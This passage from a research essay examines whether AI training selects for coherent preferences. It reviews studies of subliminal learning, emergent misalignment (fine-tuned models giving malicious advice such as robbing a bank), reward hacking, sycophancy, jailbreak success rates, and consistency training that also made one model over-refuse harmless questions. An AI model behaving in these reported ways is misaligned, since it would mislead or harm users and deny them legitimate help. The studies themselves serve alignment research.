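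Abels and colleagues told models to adopt various priorities, such as protecting the environment, and used their behaviour in one game to predict their behaviour in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model would pursue its assigned priorities perfectly. However, they drew on habits, such as repeating the previous move, as well as preferences, so preferences may not fully explain their accuracy. The study also used only one wording for each game, and the models' partners followed fixed rules that the models knew in advance.

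If developers trained models on such games, selection would act on the preferences that guided play. Even if a model answered the tests with perfect consistency, we might learn little about those preferences from its answers.

### Would coherence itself improve the work?

None of these experiments varied coherence while keeping everything else the same. Zhou and Ackerman changed the stakes but not each model's preferences. Even if the panda essays had been far better, this would not have shown that coherence helped, because a model with circular preferences could also work harder for whichever of two outcomes it preferred. Coherence could also help a model that never works harder for anything, by stopping it from undoing its own work.

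Coherence is also different from agreement with the scorer. Suppose the scorer uses the penalties from the medical example above, and a patient has a 20% chance of being ill. One model consistently treats a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm, so it rules the illness out, for an average penalty of 1. Another model switches unpredictably between ruling it out and deferring, for an average penalty of 0.75. The less consistent model does better because the consistent one weighs the two errors differently from the scorer.

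*T-pro 2.0* (2025), a report on a Russian language model, describes an experiment that comes closer to testing coherence. The developers trained a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers, on comparisons between answers. If A had beaten B and B had beaten C, they added a comparison in which A beats C. Without these extra comparisons, the reward model did worse on every measure. But the extra comparisons also gave it more data, which may have caused the improvement. To separate the two effects, the developers could have added the same number of comparisons that didn't follow from the others. The experiment also tested only the reward model, not the model whose answers it scores.

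A direct test could adapt the earlier experiment with altered copies of the shopping agent, including its check that the changes hadn't damaged other abilities. Researchers could train some copies to rank three brands of jam, and others to prefer the same brands in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). They should give both groups the same amount of training and vary which brand comes first, so that the results don't depend on one brand.

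The researchers would need to choose their measure of coherence in advance, because Ajayi and colleagues found that models look less coherent when the options vary slightly. They would also have to check that the new preferences affect what the copies buy, and not only how they answer questions, because some models have shared money in tests but kept it in games.

Next, the researchers would need a task in which circular preferences should lower the score. Suppose all three jams earn the same score, so it doesn't matter which one a copy prefers. The shop makes 20 offers, each to swap the current jam for one of the other two, chosen at random, and each swap takes one point off the score. A copy with circular preferences always likes exactly one of the other two jams better, so it accepts half the offers and loses ten points on average. A copy with a ranking stops swapping once it has its favourite.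 If it is equally likely to start with any of the three, it loses about 0.8 points on average.

This task would serve the same purpose as Zhou and Ackerman's request for effort. If the copies with circular preferences lost no more than the others, either the training had failed or they had learned to avoid the losses, for example by refusing to buy back a jam they had given up. If they lost more, that would show only that coherence can help in a task designed to penalize incoherence.

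The researchers would then give all the copies ordinary tasks from reinforcement learning and compare their scores. Jam would rarely come up in these tasks, so repeating the experiment with preferences that affect the work would be more informative. A coding agent, for example, might prefer a fast program to a short one, a short one to a readable one, and a readable one to a fast one. As with the jams, the scoring program would have to give the three equal weight. If the agent still scored lower than copies with a consistent ranking, and its other abilities were intact, its incoherence would be the likely cause.

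## How can training produce traits that it does not reward?

Training could produce coherence even if coherence never improved a model's work. An update that raises a model's score on one task usually changes its behaviour on others, and models also retain many traits from pretraining. Since 2025, researchers have made models express a preference for particular animals by training them only on numbers, and made models behave maliciously by training them to write insecure code. These experiments show that unrewarded traits can spread, but they don't show that coherence does.

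### How coherence could come along

Most weights in a network affect many kinds of behaviour. If some of the weights that help a model plan a shopping trip also affect how it compares charities, training it to plan shopping trips will change its choices between charities. The nearest biological counterpart is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. A gene's side effects usually stay much the same for many generations, but a weight's can change during a single training run, because training also adjusts the other weights that determine what that weight does.

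Choosing among checkpoints is more like genetic linkage. Developers keep or discard a whole model, so a trait can survive by being in the same checkpoint as a useful trait. In animals, sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so two that are far apart on a chromosome soon separate. Nothing reshuffles a checkpoint's traits, so it is closer to a bacterium, which passes on its whole genome when it divides.

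Coherence could also come from imitation. Models learn from text by people whose preferences are fairly consistent, and from stories whose characters mostly keep wanting the same things. But a model copies millions of authors who disagree with each other. Even if each author had coherent preferences, a mixture of them might not, just as three directors with consistent preferences can vote by majority for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

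Models also copy people's inconsistencies. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. One prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This shows only that people prefer more money, but the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. The models also gave losses more weight than equal gains after reading research that found this tendency in people, even though it was described as a bias. Because these experiments used prompts, they show how readily models imitate people but don't show what pretraining taught them.

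A bias towards simple solutions might favour coherence too, because a ranking is a compact way to store many choices. Ten options form 45 pairs, so storing an arbitrary choice for each pair takes 45 bits. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten options, so storing a ranking takes about 22 bits. With 1,000 options, the arbitrary choices take 499,500 bits and the ranking takes about 8,500. But a simple rule needn't be coherent. The rule "choose whatever comes first" takes almost no storage, and it can produce cycles.

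In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen points out that arguments about simplicity are usually about the goal alone, not all the weights a network needs to pursue it. He also suggests that a pressure for speed could favour separate habits for separate contexts, since following a habit is faster than reasoning from a general goal. Pressures for simplicity and speed could therefore have opposite effects on coherence.

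Animal development has similar biases. Adult centipedes almost always have an odd number of pairs of legs, probably because of how their segments form rather than because an even number would harm them. In animals, development determines which bodies appear, and selection then acts on those bodies. In a network, the bias and the reward can change the same weights in the same update, so their effects are harder to separate.

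Finally, a model that learns to weigh costs and benefits to solve problems might do the same when someone asks whether it would rather have a generator or a horse. This could explain why the GPT-5.4 models that Ajayi and colleagues tested were more consistent when they reasoned first. Human reading must similarly rely on abilities that evolved for other reasons, because writing is too recent for our brains to have evolved for it. But a practised reader reads words automatically, whereas a model can reason well about science and still answer a question about its preferences without reasoning.

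### Preferences that spread through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that has nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

1. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal.
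2. They had the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal.

They then asked the student about its favourite animal. When they trained and tested a student with the model's standard opening instruction, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

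A model with two weights, a and b, shows how training can produce a trait that it does not reward. Suppose the numbers the model writes depend on a score, 0.6a + 0.8b, and its preference for wolves equals b. A teacher and a student both start with a and b at 0. We then set the teacher's b to 1, which gives it a preference for wolves and raises its score from 0 to 0.8.

The student learns to match this score. Gradient descent changes its weights in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, since that is the steepest route, and stops at a = 0.48 and b = 0.64. Its number score is then 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.8, the same as the teacher's. Its preference for wolves is also about two thirds as strong as the teacher's, although wolves never appeared in its training.

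A student with a = 1.33 and b = 0 would have matched the numbers just as well without liking wolves, so training selected the liking for wolves without selecting for it.

Cloud and colleagues gave a more general version of this argument. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let g list how much each weight affects the number score. When the difference is small, an update with step size η moves the student towards the teacher by an amount proportional to

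η(g · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The argument assumes that the two start with the same weights. In a different network, the weights that affect the numbers might have no effect on wolves, or the opposite effect.

Experiments with small networks support this explanation. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students imitated teacher outputs unrelated to the task the teacher had learned. A student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy on that task, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5%, about the same as without imitation. Accuracy also fell to chance when the researchers froze the part of the network that both kinds of output shared.

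The overlap can be very slight. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a similar experiment with handwritten digits. On 78% of steps, the update that helped the student imitate the unrelated outputs also helped it recognise digits. The average overlap between the gradients for the two tasks was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The student still learned to recognise 55% of the digits.

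In language models, a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, to compare students of biased teachers with control students, which learned from numbers generated by unbiased models. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain in those runs.

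| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

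The medians leave out the less successful runs, so they overstate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that it damaged the student's general command of language.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) investigated what the student learns. They found that telling a teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern that researchers can add to a network's internal activity to change its behaviour. The teacher's numbers still passed on the preference when the researchers added the vector without mentioning cats, but passed on almost none of it when they kept the instruction and removed the vector.

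The student develops a similar vector because the vector helps it predict the teacher's numbers. Training therefore selects for the vector, and the preference for cats comes with it. For four of the 16 animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector never made the model name that animal as its favourite, and the student didn't acquire the preference either.

Subliminal learning can be fragile. The student model's rate of mentioning wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction it had seen during training. They had used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect while training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

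### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a more alarming side effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The OpenAI researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers in one subject, without giving it any malicious text to copy. It often became misaligned in other subjects too.

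One explanation is that pretraining teaches a network to play many characters, including villains, and that narrow training strengthens the villains. The OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of similar patterns in four open models by searching a million web pages of pretraining data for text that activated them. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

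Two other results suggest that much of the effect is already present before the narrow training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the training to partly predict how misaligned its answer to a particular question would be afterwards. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained-only version of Qwen3-14B on bad medical advice, then added the resulting change in weights to the finished model. Adding the change at normal strength made only 0.13% of answers misaligned, but adding it at triple strength made 15.8% misaligned, about the same as training the finished model directly.

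If this explanation is right, training selects for the villain because playing it produces bad car advice, while the villain's advice about robbing banks is only carried along. Coherence could spread in the same way. Suppose pretraining taught a model to play a careful, consistent expert, and playing this character helped it write good code. Training on code would then strengthen the character, which might also make the model's choices between charities more consistent.

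### Stopping one trait and keeping another

*Inoculation prompting* lets developers influence which traits spread from the same training answers. Oddly, it involves asking for the unwanted trait during training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both traits and showed them even in ordinary conversation. The researchers then repeated the training with the same answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

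Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The push on the log-odds of answering in Spanish is one minus the probability of a Spanish answer, so the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push towards capitals remains.

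An instruction's effect also depends on what it means to the model. An instruction that relied on an invented association, such as a character called Alice who writes in capitals, worked only after the model had learned the association.

The method also works against emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each of three training sets greatly reduced it, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One set contained insecure code, and another contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The trait may only be dormant, however, because telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out broad misalignment.

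Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, trained Llama 3 8B to predict restaurant ratings from reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings and the others always had low ones. The test data reversed this pattern. Models did much better on the test if their training instructions had told them to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading correlation.

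Inoculation prompting can stop one of two traits from spreading without changing the training answers, so it is the closest existing model for an experiment that separates coherence from performance. Researchers could train copies of a model on examples of successful planning in which every choice follows a single ranking. During training, half the copies would also get an instruction to follow a single ranking. They would then remove the instruction and test all the copies on planning and on unrelated choices. If the instructed copies planned as well as the others but were less coherent in the unrelated choices, that would suggest that planning skill can spread without general coherence.

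This wouldn't show that coherence was useless in training, because the instruction would have made those copies coherent while they trained. Similarly, an answer in English would have raised the loss in the Spanish experiment. Inoculation removes the need to learn a trait, but not the reward for displaying it. Letting the shopping agent undo its trades for free would remove the reward for coherence.

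The researchers would also need an instruction that made the model more coherent. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best elicited a behaviour before training were usually the best at stopping it from spreading, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. Small wording changes could matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its tendency to agree with wrong answers much more than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Both groups trained models to copy written answers, so inoculation might work differently in reinforcement learning.

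### Does coherence spread like this?

A liking for wolves is a single preference, whereas coherence depends on how preferences fit together. A student could acquire the liking without its other choices becoming more consistent. None of these experiments compared a teacher that ranked three animals with one whose preferences among them were circular.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that incoherence can be a side effect of training. The researchers asked models each of 175 questions 20 times. They chose clear questions, with high stakes or obvious answers, so that ambiguity and indifference were unlikely to explain contradictions. Another model then sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions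 per question. Narrow fine-tuning multiplied the number of positions by about 1.1 to 2.3.

The model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Another, trained on harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?" These models don't seem to have become consistent villains, which makes it less likely that narrow training produces a coherent character. Adding ordinary training data restored coherence in a few trials.

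Nutter and colleagues found that narrow training can damage preferences too. They trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents about AI systems with odd habits, such as promoting themselves. They then fitted utilities to its choices between outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and measured its decisiveness by averaging

|2p − 1|

over all pairs, where p is the fitted chance of choosing one outcome over the other. A pair scores 0 if the chances are even, and 100% if the model always makes the same choice. Because the chances come from a single scale, circular preferences lower the score as well. The average fell from 65.3% to 33.4%. When the researchers trained the pretrained version on the same documents and added the change in weights to the finished model, it fell only to 44.5%. They suspect that training a finished model interferes with whatever post-training, the training that follows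 pretraining, did to make it coherent.

If so, post-training should make a model more coherent than it was after pretraining. Ajayi and colleagues' results for GLM-4.5 suggest that it does, although they scored the two versions differently. Nutter and colleagues' figures also allow a comparison of models with essentially the same pretraining but different post-training.

| Pretrained model | Post-training | Decisiveness |
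|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 200,000 examples chosen by the researchers | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | The developer's full post-training | 65.3% |
| OLMo-3-32B | "Instruct" version | 61.3% |
| OLMo-3-32B | "Think" version | 33.2% |

Pretraining alone can't explain these differences. But the models also differ in ability, and the researchers suspect that their question format distorted some other results for the Think version. A model that was indifferent between many outcomes would also score low, even if its preferences were coherent.

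Post-training might make models more decisive without rewarding consistent preferences. Users generally want clear answers, so training may teach models to commit to one. A model with this habit might also pick one when a researcher asks whether it would prefer a kayak or a horse.

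## Does any step in AI development select for coherence directly?

A filter selects for coherence directly if it scores how well a model's preferences fit together, whether or not this helps with any task. Developers' usual filters don't seem to do this. The closest is consistency training, which rewards a model for giving the same answer when an irrelevant part of the question changes.

### What each filter measures

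| Filter | What it measures | Coherent preferences? | Anything close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | How well the model predicts a given text | No | Only if developers add consistency training |
| Reward | How good each attempt at a task is | No | Effort wasted within one task |
| Tests before release | Abilities, honesty and safety | Anthropic measures preferences, but mainly to learn what they are | Whether a user's opinion changes the answer |
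| Release decisions | Test results, especially on serious risks | No sign of it | Possibly, through tests of misbehaviour |
| Users' choices | Usefulness and satisfaction | No | Whether the model's character is pleasant and steady |

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning score a model's answer to each prompt separately and add up the scores. None of the separate scores can show a cycle in the model's preferences.

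Suppose a model compares jams A, B and C in pairs, and earns a point each time it chooses A over B, B over C, or A over C. The ranking A, B, C earns three points. The circular choices A over B, B over C, and C over A earn two points, the same as the ranking A, C, B. The ranking C, B, A earns none. On average, the six possible rankings earn 1.5 points, and so do the two possible circles.

The rankings and the circles have the same average score however we score the three answers, provided we score each answer separately. If we reverse all of a model's choices, the original and reversed choices together include both answers to every question, so their two scores always add up to the same total. The two circles are reversals of each other, and the six rankings form three such pairs. Scoring answers separately can therefore favour one particular ranking, and a model that learns that ranking will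 be coherent, but it can't favour rankings over circles in general.

However, a single prompt can cover a long task, and a series of trades within the task that leads back to the starting point can lower the reward. Training then selects for coherence indirectly, through its effect on performance.

### Preferences in system cards

Developers publish the results of their pre-release tests in a system card. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers software engineering, honesty, the ability to sabotage work and sycophancy, among other things. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the item closest to incoherence, because a sycophantic model's answer depends on who is asking.

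Anthropic also measures preferences. The blog post *Do LLMs have stable preferences* mentions that the company asked Claude Opus 4 to choose between pairs of tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's task preferences and on trade-offs involving its welfare. According to *Task Preferences*, an independent summary of that card, the comparisons used 3,600 invented tasks. The best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Mythos Preview's preferences correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other tested model, and it was the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks involving more autonomy.

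These results show what the model prefers, not how consistent its preferences are. Suppose a model prefers each of three hard tasks to each of three easy ones, but among the hard tasks it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its choices would still correlate strongly with difficulty.

*Section 5* of the same summary reports that Mythos Preview's answers about itself were harder to change by nudging than those of earlier models. This resistance is a little closer to coherence, but Anthropic uses it as a sign that the answers are reliable. Stability can also depend on how researchers ask. In the blog post's tests of GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5, the ratings inferred from the models' choices changed when the models had to answer in a structured format instead of freely.

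Anthropic seems to report these preferences without making them a condition of release. They are part of its model welfare assessment, which concerns whether a model might have experiences or interests that matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 separately lists the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities. These evaluations cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. A model could pass all of them even if its preferences between tasks were circular.

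A measurement can influence training even if it doesn't affect a release. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained to answer them. Anthropic was investigating this at the time. If training did reward particular answers, later measurements might show more stable preferences even though the model's choices in its work had not changed.

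Users would rarely notice a cycle either, but they do notice a model's character. Pres and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users became frustrated with its sycophancy. That model's opinions varied with the user's, but the users were complaining about flattery. A model that flattered everyone in the same way might have annoyed them just as much. In Sober's terms, there was selection against flattery, and the inconsistency may only have been removed along with it.

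### How consistency training works

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore a user's opinion about the answer to a question. One of their two methods works as follows:

1. Ask the model a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options, and record its response.
2. Add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as a remark that the user likes the wrong option.
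3. Train the model to give its recorded response to the altered question.

The loss is

loss = −log P(response to the plain question | altered question)

so it falls as the model becomes more likely to repeat itself. The target is the model's own response, not the correct one. If the model answers 5 to the plain question, training rewards it for answering 5 again when a user suggests 6. The training therefore selects for consistency even where consistency doesn't make the answer more accurate.

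The other method compares the network's internal activity on the two prompts and penalises the average squared difference. The researchers first tested whether matching the activity would help. They recorded the activity of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on plain questions and copied it in while the model processed the altered versions. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

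The table shows how training affected the models' responses. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which the models took without added cues.

| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
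| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

All the models became more consistent, while their MMLU scores changed by less than two points. Training each model on its own responses seems to have protected its abilities. Training Gemini on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, lowered its MMLU score to 66.4%.

Consistency also affected which trained copies the researchers kept. They trained each model several times with different learning rates and chose the copy with the best harmonic mean of the two kinds of score:

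2 × consistency × capability / (consistency + capability)

The harmonic mean favours balance. Scores of 80 and 80 give 80, while scores of 60 and 100 give only 75.

The same training had a clearer drawback when Irpan and colleagues used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful. On one test, the share of attacks on Gemini that succeeded fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, down from 98.1% to 73.1% on one small test and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. The researchers had kept only training examples in which the model refused the request without the jailbreak, so this version rewarded refusal as well as consistency.

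Consistency training is the closest thing we have to an intervention on coherence. The sycophancy results suggest that developers can make a model more consistent without making it much more capable, so greater consistency need not come from greater general capability. The results don't show that consistency is useless, because MMLU questions contain no user opinions, so being swayed by such opinions can't lower a model's score. When a user suggests a wrong answer, a model that would otherwise answer correctly does better if it ignores the suggestion.

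### Is it selection for consistency that changes the model?

Consistency training also trains a model on its own output, which might change the model even without any reward for consistency. Africa and Mani (2026) tested for this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They applied seven consistency methods to 108 models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave, and trained some models on a single response to each prompt, without scoring or comparing responses.

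This simpler training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, so much of the reduction that some consistency methods achieved may have come from training on the model's own output. But the simpler training reduced sycophancy by only 0.7 points. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the researchers generated three responses and kept the one the model was most confident in, and by 7.8 points when the model revised its own drafts. The steps for choosing or refining responses therefore seem to have increased sycophancy, although Africa and Mani report a statistically significant difference from the simpler training for only one method.

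Choosing responses by confidence can increase a hitchhiking trait, meaning one that the score doesn't measure. Suppose half of a model's responses are flattering, and these always get higher confidence scores than the rest. If we keep the highest-scoring of three responses, it will be flattering unless none of the three is, so the share of flattering responses rises to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If confidence were unrelated to flattery, the share would stay at 50%.

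Irpan and colleagues' methods had larger effects. Training on responses reduced reward hacking by 48.5 points but increased sycophancy by 10.0, and training on internal activity reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points but increased sycophancy by 18.8. Africa and Mani explain that their models were often sycophantic even on the plain prompts, so training spread the habit to the altered ones. Selection for consistency can therefore strengthen a bad trait that is already consistent.

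In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) came closer to selecting for a stable character. They gave Gemma 3 27B a list of individually harmless facts about Hitler's life, which can lead a model to answer as Hitler. They then trained it to respond the same way with the list as it had without it. When they trained on responses, the model stopped taking on any of the 44 characters they tested, 43 of which had not appeared in training.

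The same approach almost eliminated the frustration Gemma expresses when a user keeps rejecting its work. The three methods that matched internal activity rather than responses made the frustration worse, so rewarding one kind of consistency can reduce another. Training on responses also made inoculation prompting more reliable, because restoring the instruction used in training rarely brought back the unwanted trait.

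### From consistent answers to coherent preferences

A model can pass every test of this kind and still have circular preferences. It might always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, however we word the questions. Training it to give the same answer whichever option comes first would remove the cycles caused by position bias, but not this one.

Consistency training could make cycles more common. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. If we ask each question once, the chance of a cycle in either direction is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28%. If training then made the model always give its more common answer, the chance would be 100%.

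A model with coherent preferences might still fail a consistency test. If it is indifferent between two jams, it can pick one at random each time we ask without violating the axioms.

Pres and colleagues propose a more general method that could select for coherent preferences directly. They would score a group of answers together and add the result to the ordinary training score:

total score = ordinary score + λ × average φ

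Here φ is high when the answers in a group are consistent, and λ sets how much this matters. For preferences, φ could be 0 when three choices fit a ranking and −1 when they form a cycle. Ladders of graded outcomes could provide a similar reward. The eight case studies that Pres and colleagues discuss deal with problems such as sycophancy, contradictory factual claims and unfaithful explanations, and none concerns preferences of this kind.

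A model could get a perfect consistency score (φ) by ranking everything alphabetically. Because consistency scores can reward useless behaviour like this, Pres and colleagues recommend combining them with ordinary training. They also accept that enforcing consistency might make models worse at tasks that need flexibility, and say that how much worse is an open question.

### Will development push towards coherence?

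In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue that coherence is increasingly "trained in directly". Their main subject is functional welfare, meaning dispositions and behaviour that resemble signs of high or low welfare and vary with how well a model represents itself as achieving its goals. They expect functional welfare to become more robust as models develop more coherent goals and characters.

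They point to two kinds of training that select for coherence directly. One teaches models to judge their own reliability, so that a model giving itself a 70% chance of being right is right about 70% of the time. The other includes consistency training and methods for giving a model a steady character. They also expect the way people use AI to create pressure for coherence. An agent on a long task has to respond sensibly to repeated setbacks, and an agent that works with others has to be predictable enough for them to plan around it.

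These pressures towards consistency are real, but they don't select directly for coherent preferences. An agent can judge its own reliability perfectly and still prefer jam A to jam B, B to C, and C to A. Much of the cited work on training is research into methods, which is better evidence of what developers can select for than of what they routinely do. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that current models' characters still drift during long conversations.

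Their own experiments suggest that giving a model a steady character could worsen its task performance. They trained Gemma 3 27B to have a joyful character, which made it express less frustration when a user rejected its answers. But the share of planted errors it caught fell from 40.5% to 24.5%. This was a single training run on one model. If this drop is typical, filters for task performance would work against this kind of character training.

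In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler gives reasons to expect less unity. Evolution selects whole organisms that have to survive, whereas AI developers select parameters, network designs, training procedures and data according to how well they serve a purpose. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals, such as cattle that produce more milk but need people to look after them. Training doesn't reward an AI system for surviving, so Drexler expects no drive to survive by default. For example, training a system to win a game doesn't reward it for wanting to play often.

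Drexler allows for exceptions. Models can learn goal-directed behaviour from human writing, and reinforcement learning over long interactions can also produce it. He claims that such behaviour depends on particular choices in development and does not follow from capability alone.

This argument is about drives, not the axioms of expected utility. A chess program could consistently prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing without having any preference about being switched off. The filters, as Drexler describes them, could also select for coherence by selecting for performance.

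The argument is more relevant to coherence when a product combines several models. Each model could do well when tested alone, but together they might keep undoing each other's changes. Only a filter that scored the combined product would penalise this wasted work.

Drexler's account fits the main filters better, because they mostly score results. Jhaveri and colleagues may still be right that longer tasks will favour more consistency, but this wouldn't require the drives that Drexler doubts. An agent that manages someone's savings for a year needs to weigh risk against return in the same way throughout, but it doesn't need any preference about whether it keeps running.
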